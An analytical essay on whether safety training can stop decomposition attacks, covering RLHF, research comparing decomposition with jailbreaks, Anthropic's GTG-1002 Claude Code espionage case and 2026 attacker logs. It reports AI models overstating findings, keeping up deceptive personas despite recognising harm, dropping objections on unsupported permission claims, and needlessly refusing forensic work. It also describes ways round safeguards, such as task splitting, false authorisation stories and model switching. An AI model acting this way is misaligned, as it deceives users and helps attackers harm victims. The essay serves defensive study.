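# Can safety training alone stop AI misuse carried out through harmless-looking tasks?

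## What safety training teaches a model, and what the model cannot see

In a decomposition attack, a person with a harmful goal splits it into requests that each look harmless, sends them to an AI model and combines the answers. People split up harmless projects in the same way. Someone who wants to build a robot might ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example because the questions serve one task without being rewordings of each other. No single question shows that the person is building a robot, even though the combined answers explain how to build one. A forbidden goal can be split and hidden in the same way.

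AI companies try to keep their models from helping with such goals partly through safety training, meaning any training that changes a model's own behaviour to reduce harm. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). How well safety training can work against decomposition depends on what the training rewards and what information the model has when it answers.

### How RLHF works

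A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for turning such a model into an assistant: training it to respond to questions, fitting a second model to human preferences, and optimising the first model against the second. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods the company reused for ChatGPT.

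For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The team first trained the model GPT-3 to imitate good answers, mostly written by the labellers, to about 13,000 prompts. For a further set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. From these pairs the team fitted a reward model, a network that gives a single score $r(x, y)$ to answer $y$ in reply to $x$. The reward model's estimate that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

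$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as well as possible.

In the last step the model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its basic form the objective is

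$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the context: everything the model can read when it answers, usually the current conversation and any files or tool results in it. $D$ is the collection of contexts in the training data.
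- $y$ is the answer, and $r(x, y)$ the reward model's score for it.
- $\pi$ is the model under training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that it gives answer $y$ in context $x$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training contexts and over the answers that the model samples.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

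The penalty is used because the reward model reflects human judgement imperfectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only to maximise the score may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Some recent developers leave the penalty out. RLHF has also become one stage among several, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training with different methods. Neither change affects the argument that follows.

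### The same words get the same answers

Everything in the objective is a function of $x$ and $y$. The user's purpose does not appear. For each context one can even write down the model that maximises the objective exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with a high score gain probability and answers with a low score lose it, at a rate that $\beta$ controls. Two people who send the same context therefore get the same distribution of answers, whatever they intend. The wording may differ between them, since the model samples, but the difference carries no information about who asked.

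Better labelling would not give a model information that is missing from its input. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the learned reward from the true one that developers would use if they had it, and defines even the true reward on the prompt and the reply alone. Another training method would not supply the missing information either. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model in general as a map from input text to a probability distribution over output text. However much training changes this map, it adds nothing to the input.

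Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, acknowledged that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted. For a while they had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Labellers instead checked for narrower properties that they could judge from the text, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

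Some contexts do contain clues to purpose, and training can teach a model to use them. The test set *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. A good model should help fully with the benign version, hold back on the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one. This is sensible to teach, and it should catch people who reveal a malicious purpose. But the attacker writes the request, so someone who knows how legitimate users phrase a question can copy their phrasing and easily invent a respectable reason for asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes this objection to safety systems that infer a user's circumstances from the content of the request.

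A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. To refuse every such request, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

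Suppose that 10,000 legitimate users and one attacker need the same answer and ask for it in the same words. If the model answers, it helps all 10,001. If it refuses, it stops the attacker, provided that the answer is not available elsewhere, but it also turns away 10,000 people who meant no harm. Refusing only some of the time does not solve the problem. At a refusal rate of 1%, about 100 legitimate users lose the answer, while an attacker who needs five such answers still has about a 95% chance of getting all five on the first attempt, and can ask again for any that are missing. Blanket refusal can still be the right policy, but only where preventing the one harm matters more than helping 10,000 legitimate users. That may be true of a few catastrophic harms, but it is hard to believe when the request is for an email.

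Current models refuse a minority of the pieces. Liao and colleagues took 600 harmful goals, turned each into five neutral-sounding questions and put these to eight models. On average, the models refused 3.2% of the questions outright, refused 7.2% in part and answered the rest. DeepSeek-Chat refused most often, at 11%, and its recombined answers were rated comparatively less harmful, so refusing pieces does seem to reduce harm somewhat. GPT-5.2 refused under 2% outright but held back part of its answer on 19%, and what remained was still useful after recombination. Language models judged the harm, so the comparison is rough. It is clearer that the refusals would also have affected anyone else who sent the same questions.

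### How decomposition attacks differ from jailbreaks

A jailbreak tries to obtain a forbidden answer directly, by getting the model to answer a request its developers intended it to refuse. Whether it takes one message or a long conversation, a successful jailbreak ends in an output the model should not have produced. A decomposition attack can succeed without any such output. In Glukhov and colleagues' formal account, a jailbreak either succeeds or fails, depending on whether an output falls into a set of forbidden outputs. Success in a decomposition attack is a matter of degree, measured by how much the permitted answers add to what the attacker already knew.

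Jailbreaks and decomposition attacks pose different problems for training. A successful jailbreak means that training failed to make the model behave as intended, so more or better training is at least the right kind of remedy. A decomposition attack can succeed even when the model behaves exactly as intended. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) likewise conclude in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a malicious output.

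Glukhov and colleagues also compared decomposition with an established automated jailbreak. In both attacks, a small model questioned a larger one, which was protected by filters on questions and answers. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The score measured how much the attacking model's confidence in the right option rose, weighted by its final confidence, so a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. On the biology questions, decomposition scored 0.95 and the jailbreak 0.43 when a Mistral model did the attacking, and 0.59 and 0.28 with a Llama model. With the Mistral model, the filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack, compared with 1.15 per jailbreak attack.

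The Mistral model's advantage on chemistry was within the noise, the comparison involved only one jailbreak method, and picking the right option in a test is far from being able to use the knowledge. Still, the results fit how the two methods work. The jailbreak had to get a forbidden question past the filters and obtain a clear answer, while decomposition collected something useful from each permitted exchange.

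### Where the pieces come together

How much of an attack the model can read depends on where the attacker sends the pieces. There are four settings to keep apart.

**One conversation.** The robot builder asks all three questions in the same chat. When the sensor question arrives, $x$ also contains the battery and motor questions and the model's answers. The model can read all of this, but it gave the earlier answers before it could know what would follow. The same is true of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, as long as the earlier steps remain in its context.

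A new chat normally begins with an empty context, so the model that receives the sensor question cannot see the other two conversations, even though they come from the same account. Memory features change this a little. As Liao and colleagues note, some companies now let a model draw on saved notes or earlier chats, though these features are designed for convenience and may not carry over the details that matter. The company is better placed than the model to connect the conversations, because its records tie all three to one account.

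When an attacker splits a task across several accounts, the model reads one piece at a time, and the company's records hold all the pieces with no reliable sign that they belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests that a service can link to each other from the requests whose answers reach the same person. These groups can differ because one attacker can hold many accounts, and several unrelated people can share one.

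**Several models or companies.** The builder asks one company's model about batteries and another's about motors, and leaves the remaining work to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Each model receives only its own piece of the work. No company holds the full record, and there may be no record at all of the part that runs on the builder's own machine.

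Defences can likewise be stateless or stateful. A stateless safeguard judges each request on its own, while a stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and judges them together. Within a conversation, a trained model can take account of earlier turns because they are part of $x$. Between conversations, it is stateless unless the company's software puts something from the past into its context. The AI Snake Oil essay argues that reviewing an account after the fact is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine, and perhaps a real attack as evidence of intent.

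Keeping a history of requests helps a monitor only if it groups them correctly. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that can group all the requests serving one attack can stop it before the last piece goes out. The attack gets through if the monitor splits those requests across separate histories. Merging unrelated users into one history can also make their innocent questions look like a plot. Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve when it cannot link the accounts.

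### What "enough" would mean

It would be unfair to expect training to stop every attack, since no safeguard does, or to blame the model for harm the attacker could have done without it. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a model's help that they could not do otherwise. Sun and colleagues build this into their tests by including a task only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own model cannot complete it alone, and the service ought to allow each piece when it arrives by itself.

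On tasks like these, training alone is enough if the trained model, with no monitor, account record or identity check around it, keeps the attack success rate low in all four settings and still serves legitimate users. The attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful tasks that the attacker completes, and it should stay low even when the attacker retries. The legitimate users who matter most are those who send matched benign requests, which ask for the same help an attacker needs. A defence can do well on everyday traffic and still fail these users. Sun and colleagues let a defence block at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. These caps are a judgement, and a company worried about engineered pandemics could reasonably accept more refusals in biology. In the example with 10,000 users, the 1% cap allows 100 refusals, while blanket refusal would turn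 away all 10,000.

When a harmful task is split into harmless-looking pieces within one conversation, the model has all the pieces in its context, and a developer can in principle reward it for recognizing what they add up to. The standard RLHF setup does not do this by default because it scores one answer to one prompt at a time. However, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes treating a full conversation as one unit with a single reward at the end. Experiments would have to show how well such training works. When the pieces arrive in separate contexts, a trained model can only respond by giving less help with a piece to everybody who asks for it.

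For some content, training the model to refuse is the right approach. The AI Snake Oil essay makes an exception for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used, and notes that many developers refuse all nude images and accept losing the legitimate ones. Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. On misuse, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Their remaining disagreement is over how many harmful goals depend on a piece of help that a company could refuse to everyone without blocking too much legitimate use.

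## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In 2025 a group of hackers used Claude to break into organisations, after splitting the work into tasks that looked like ordinary security testing. The main public account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

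The hackers used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They connected it to other software, mostly freely available security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The code they wrote themselves was mainly a framework that tied these parts together and ran the attacks.

### How the hackers and the model divided the work

The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

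An attack began when an operator entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Where this worked, it collected passwords and other credentials, used them to reach further systems, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets. At the main turning points, they also decided whether Claude should move from mapping a network to attacking it, whether it should use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. In its summary of the same title, Anthropic puts the number of such decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign.

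In one example from the full report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. The figure describes the running attacks and seems to leave out building the framework behind them. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it.

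Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress further details under oath in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). By his preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. He also said that the hackers used only techniques that security specialists already knew. If both statements are right, the hackers gained speed and scale from Claude.

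Claude made errors that reduced this advantage. It often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Splitting the work and lying about its purpose

According to Anthropic, the hackers got Claude to take part by giving it small tasks without the wider context and by lying to it about who was asking and why.

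The framework split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password was valid, and passed them to Claude one at a time. It also tracked each attack's progress and collected the results from many sessions. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried out the tasks without access to the malicious purpose of the whole attack.

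Anthropic's description leaves some doubt about whether Claude or other software split the attack into tasks. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for further copies of Claude. In the next, separate "orchestration logic" tracks the attack and combines the results. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) interpret the case as one where a program outside the model divided the work. If a copy of Claude planned the attack, it must have read something about the aim, and better training might have made it refuse, but no copy needed to read the aim if ordinary software did the planning. The framework may instead have held the overall aim while a copy of Claude planned the details of each phase.

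The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to engage in the attack. According to Graham, the hackers first deceived the model, then set up a network of many accounts in which separate copies of Claude worked on parts of the attacks.

Splitting the task keeps information out of the context, while the false story puts untrue information in. The hackers had good reason to want both. A question about battery chemistry needs no excuse, but a request to probe a company's network does, because the company may not have agreed to it. Many companies do agree, and pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers use many of the same tools as GTG-1002. A tester's request for help with a scan is a matched benign request in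 the strict sense, because it differs from an intruder's only in having the owner's permission, which the model cannot check.

The campaign therefore combined a decomposition attack with a jailbreak. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused, or whether it would have done the same tasks without the false story, so the case is weak evidence that splitting an attack into small tasks is enough to defeat a well-trained model. It is better evidence that splitting makes a lie easier to believe, because a short task contains little that could contradict the lie.

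### Two weeks to the first alarm

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security. The company runs several automated systems that look for suspicious use, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which security companies use to search for patterns typical of malicious software. One of these systems raised an alarm, and human investigators took over. Anthropic has not said which system it was, only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

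Over the next ten days the investigators worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the very large amount of data. Brown and colleagues, who have since built a monitor that joins sessions automatically, write that Anthropic identified the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". Anthropic has not published its procedure, so this is their interpretation, but it fits an investigation that found the accounts over several days. The first signal may well have come from a single session or account, and the investigators seem to have joined the sessions mainly afterwards, to establish the extent of the campaign.

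At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden the origin of its traffic behind a private network, split the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. Hiding the origin made the operation hard to trace in the company's records, but it did not affect how Claude responded to requests.

Two weeks is a long time compared with the attacks, since Claude could extract a database in an afternoon. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and banning Claude accounts could not revoke that access. Detection ended this use of Claude, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

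Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also started work on new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts, and shared technical indicators of the attack with partners, including other AI developers. These measures concern detection and investigation, and Anthropic names no change to how it trains Claude to refuse. Disrupting one group did not end the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same operating model has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

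### Doubts about the evidence and the autonomy

Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to recognise the same attackers. He added that the techniques were standard and that methods for detecting them already existed. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to make them public. Private sharing would help the defenders who received the indicators, but it does not help outsiders test the report's claims.

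Some researchers and AI practitioners went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). When a US senator reacted to the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him, The Stack reported. LeCun meant that AI companies were using the incident to get rules that favoured them. Anthropic does have an interest in how people read the case, and Graham used his testimony to argue for government testing of models and limits on chip exports to China. But that interest is not evidence that Anthropic invented the case. Graham repeated the main facts under oath, though his testimony adds little independent support because it comes from the same company.

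The more substantial dispute is over how much Claude did by itself. Researchers cited in an Ars Technica article (reproduced in the AI Incident Database) accepted that AI speeds up work such as log analysis, but doubted that it could automate a complex chain of tasks with so little human help. Many compared AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that has not greatly increased what hackers can do. They also thought the small number of successes made the campaign less impressive. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often humans had stepped in, or how reliable the results were.

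Anthropic's own statements partly support the critics. The company called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, but Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic", and that Claude did not move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a human had reviewed the list. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publication, changing the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough internal estimate of Claude's share of the work once an attack was running.

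Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it accepted. One researcher in the Ars Technica article confused the two by asking why the models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. An operator could meet many refusals, rephrase each request, and still have the model do most of the work. But the researcher did find a real gap, because judging how well the safety training held up requires knowing how often Claude refused and what it refused, and neither is public.

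Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that a Chinese state group would choose an American service whose owner was likely to notice, when it could have used a private model. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. There is no direct evidence for this, but if she is right, the two weeks it took to detect them may be a poor estimate of how long a group trying to stay hidden could have continued.

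How autonomously Claude worked matters less for the question of training than for cybersecurity in general. Even if Claude did only half of the tactical work, it still helped with real intrusions. The missing prompts matter more because, without them, outsiders cannot check whether a more careful model would have found the tasks suspicious. Anthropic says the tasks looked legitimate in isolation, but that description partly excuses its own model.

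### What better training could have changed

The early tasks gave Claude the least evidence of misuse. An honest tester might also ask it to list the services on a network and explain that this is part of a security test. Training could make Claude demand proof of the owner's permission, but an attacker can forge a letter as easily as a job title. Training Claude to refuse all such work would take the tool away from the defenders Anthropic wants to help. Writing code to exploit a particular weakness is a harder case, because the possible damage is greater and fewer people need the help. A developer might reasonably refuse it to users it has not checked, but this would also hinder some legitimate testers, who need to show that a weakness is real.

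The later tasks are harder to explain as security testing. In the database example, Claude logged in with harvested credentials, extracted password hashes, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. A tester might do some of these things to show what an intruder could do, but it is much harder to see why a tester would sort a client's data by intelligence value. If these steps ran in one session, as the example suggests, Claude had enough in its context to doubt that it was helping with a security test, and a model trained to compare a claimed purpose with the work as a whole might have stopped.

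The same is true of the records Claude kept. It wrote files listing the discovered systems, the stolen credentials, the extracted data and the progress of the attack, and the hackers used these to resume work after interruptions. Any copy of Claude that read such a file had information about much of the attack, however small its own task was. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude worked without the broader malicious context, and better training would probably have helped most in these cases.

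Refusals at this stage would have come late, since the hackers were already inside the network. The hackers could also have adapted by splitting the work into shorter sessions and keeping the records away from the model. People or other software would then have had to do more of the planning and sorting, so Claude would have saved the hackers less labour. This kind of training could have made the campaign slower and more expensive, even if it could not have prevented it.

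Other warning signs did not have to appear in any session. Attacks on some thirty organisations in several countries make the claim of a routine defensive test less plausible, but Claude kept a separate context for each target, so no copy of it needed to read about more than one. The number of accounts and the combined rate of requests were also visible only in Anthropic's records.

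## What attackers' own logs showed in 2026

The public account of GTG-1002 lacks the attackers' prompts and the model's replies, but such records became available for some other attackers in 2026. Two groups of security researchers, Cisco Talos and OALABS, recovered logs that attackers' coding agents had left on computers. In September, Anthropic described a larger set of cases from its own records.

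Some of these attackers split their work so that no single session showed its aim. In other cases, the harm was visible in the session, but the model went ahead because the user claimed to have permission. Better training is much more likely to prevent the second kind of failure.

### Where the evidence came from

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep records of their sessions on the machine where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected such records from hackers using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed them online. Talos describes about ten cases in detail but does not say how many people or sessions its collection covers.

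Logs of this kind record what the user typed and what the model did, but they can't show whether the user was telling the truth. Talos found it difficult to tell whether people doing security testing had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Some records are also incomplete. Talos recovered instruction files, tools and results from one operator who harvested passwords and access keys from vulnerable web servers, but it recovered no conversation, so the files don't show whether the model ever objected.

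OALABS studied a single intruder in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026). According to the article's summary, which Tiberium reposted, a friend of the researchers found that someone had taken over his server and was using it to attack others. He copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions. The intruder breached 14 companies, according to the title of Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

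The intruder's copy of Claude Code came from a software developer whose server had been compromised in February 2026. It still contained the developer's earlier sessions on website design and other harmless projects, so the total of 1,000 may include some of them. If the developer's login came with the software, Anthropic's records would have linked the intrusions to a customer with months of ordinary use.

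Anthropic's September report draws on records from the company's own service. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, and weapons and biological research. The company can connect sessions and accounts that could not be linked using a log from one machine. But it usually can't see what happens in an operation after the results leave Claude, and readers depend largely on its summaries of the conversations.

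### How often the models refused

Neither Talos nor Anthropic gives an overall refusal rate. Help Net Security reports that the OALABS intruder easily bypassed most of the agents' guardrails, which implies that a few held but doesn't show how many.

The closest thing to a refusal rate comes from an Iranian operator whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006. He used free accounts to build malware and pages that steal passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious direct requests. He also broke projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Anthropic says its safeguards performed "less consistently" when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions, but it gives no figure for those sessions.

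This fits the idea that splitting a task lowers the chance of refusal, but it is not a controlled comparison. The split requests may have been for different things, and Anthropic does not say how many direct requests there were. Some of the results also had a fairly obvious purpose, such as a fake login page for an antivirus product, which forwarded whatever victims typed to the operator. The sessions involved in making it probably did not all look innocent.

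Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection" on any of the models or platforms it examined, but its own cases are more mixed. When novices asked for help attacking companies' websites, the models often demanded proof of authorisation. One Brazilian Portuguese-speaking tester's logs contain 64 sessions. The agent refused to help him run an exploit against a live website and refused to give him a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a short claim of ownership was enough to get the agent to attack passwords. Some of these attacks hit infrastructure that he had acknowledged in the logs did not belong to the target.

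The models evidently sometimes asked for authorisation, but not reliably. This is more hopeful for training than if they had never refused, because developers can train for consistency.

### When no session showed the aim

A group in northern Yemen, which Anthropic calls GTG-87001, used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once: one wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it in full. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

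Software for estimating a vehicle's position or tuning its controls is useful in many civilian projects. A model that sees only such a task, with no mention of a weapon, has little evidence of the user's purpose. Refusing all flight-control work would turn away hobbyists and drone makers.

Talos studied Hephaestus, an attack toolkit whose operators divided the work in advance among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles. The operators also wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an intrusion. No agent had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

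Attackers do not always hide the plan from the model so carefully. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, used a lead AI agent to divide work among other agents. Like GTG-1002, the group also saved files so that later sessions could continue the campaign. Its files contained target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions. Both the lead agent and any agent that loaded these files therefore had clues to the wider aim.

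Anthropic's own account sometimes suggests that aims it describes as hidden were not. It says each request in GTG-27006, a Russian procurement operation, seemed mundane, whether it was for a price inquiry, a tender document or a search for suppliers. Yet the same person had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A better-trained model could have refused to write the briefings, but it would still have had no reason to refuse a price inquiry in a separate session, and someone would have had to connect the two.

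The dating apps run by a Chinese studio, GTG-15001, raise a similar doubt. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic says the deception was not visible from inside any exchange, but the studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. In a small number of sampled exchanges, Claude had enough information to act differently. It identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned serious illness or distress, but stayed in character anyway.

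An aim can also stay hidden until late in a single conversation. One of Talos's subjects asked for a tool that could flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test his own defences. The model agreed after some questions about the target. He mentioned Android televisions only later, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then resisted repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool, so training could have helped only by making the model more cautious about the first request.

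### When the model took the user's word

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* presents task-splitting as the main lesson of the Talos study. Talos gives more weight to unverified claims. It lists splitting as one of several effective methods, but says that most of the time the user asserted permission and the model complied. Those attacks did not depend on splitting to succeed.

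The OALABS intruder seems to belong mainly in this group. He often gave vague instructions, and Claude researched exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected data. The OALABS researchers, quoted by TechRadar, said he did not need to be an expert and only had to frame his prompts correctly. They found no evidence that he had made money from the data. Since Claude carried out so many stages of the intrusions itself, its sessions must often have contained evidence of what it was doing, but it had no way to check whether he had permission.

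Sometimes the session also contained evidence that the user was lying. In another Talos case, a man was building a system to email tens of millions of addresses in bulk. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". The user then made one unsupported claim about where the addresses came from, and the model withdrew its objection. It also invented an explanation for why the lists carried the names of other businesses, although the user elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences.

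In two long sessions, a Chinese-speaking user gave an innocent reason for work that involved connecting to live surveillance-camera services. The agent carried out more than 4,200 actions, found recordings it could open without an account, and built software for watching them, even though the services it connected to did not fit the user's explanation.

Training could plausibly reduce failures like these. Developers can reward a model for checking a claim against the files, targets and earlier messages in its context, and for maintaining an objection until the user provides evidence that answers it. They could also train a model not to treat a saved note as proof. A Russian-speaking fraud operator had saved his claim of permission in the model's persistent memory, so it applied to every later session and he didn't have to argue for it again.

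A claim that fits everything in the session is much harder to deal with. Talos also found an apparently legitimate researcher looking for security flaws in return for payment from the company concerned. His instructions listed the systems he could and could not test and the rewards on offer. With the model's help, he produced more than 40 organised findings. His requests are the benign counterparts of this kind of attack, and a careful intruder could write the same instructions. OALABS doubts that even humans can reliably distinguish authorised testing from real hacking.

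Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos. Training a model to require stronger evidence would have been sensible in the email and camera cases. But when a liar can supply the same evidence as an honest user, someone outside the conversation has to check whether the user has permission.

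### What attackers did after a refusal

Many attackers asked again when Claude refused. In one of three linked Chinese surveillance operations, which Anthropic groups as GTG-14021, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anthropic acknowledges the failure and says it is using the findings in its safeguards and in model training. That is reasonable, because the harmful purpose was in the request and Claude had already recognised it once.

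Others softened the request. The builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, GTG-84005, negotiated more acceptable wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, GTG-04001, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused this request, the most dangerous he had made, and he continued his operation using stories with anonymous sources instead.

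The other common response to a refusal was to change models. A Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos study wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He argued at length with a model that refused, then moved to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case his agent copied an application's database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. Training the first model differently could not have prevented this once a capable enough uncensored model was available.

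A platform for virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude automatically sent biology prompts to more permissive models if Claude would reject them. Its developer tested the system to make sure those prompts did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer presented the work as a remedy for excessive refusals. Writing software that sends requests to different models is an ordinary task, but the purpose of this test may have given Claude some reason to ask questions.

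Attackers who switch models do not always get an equal replacement. Anthropic's biological classifiers, which are separate from the model and block requests regardless of how it would respond, kept a researcher working on bird flu from using the company's stronger models. He used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 instead, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models gave him limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, but losing access to the best model plausibly reduced the help he got. The size of such a reduction depends largely on how good the next available model is.

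### Why these cases give no rate of misuse

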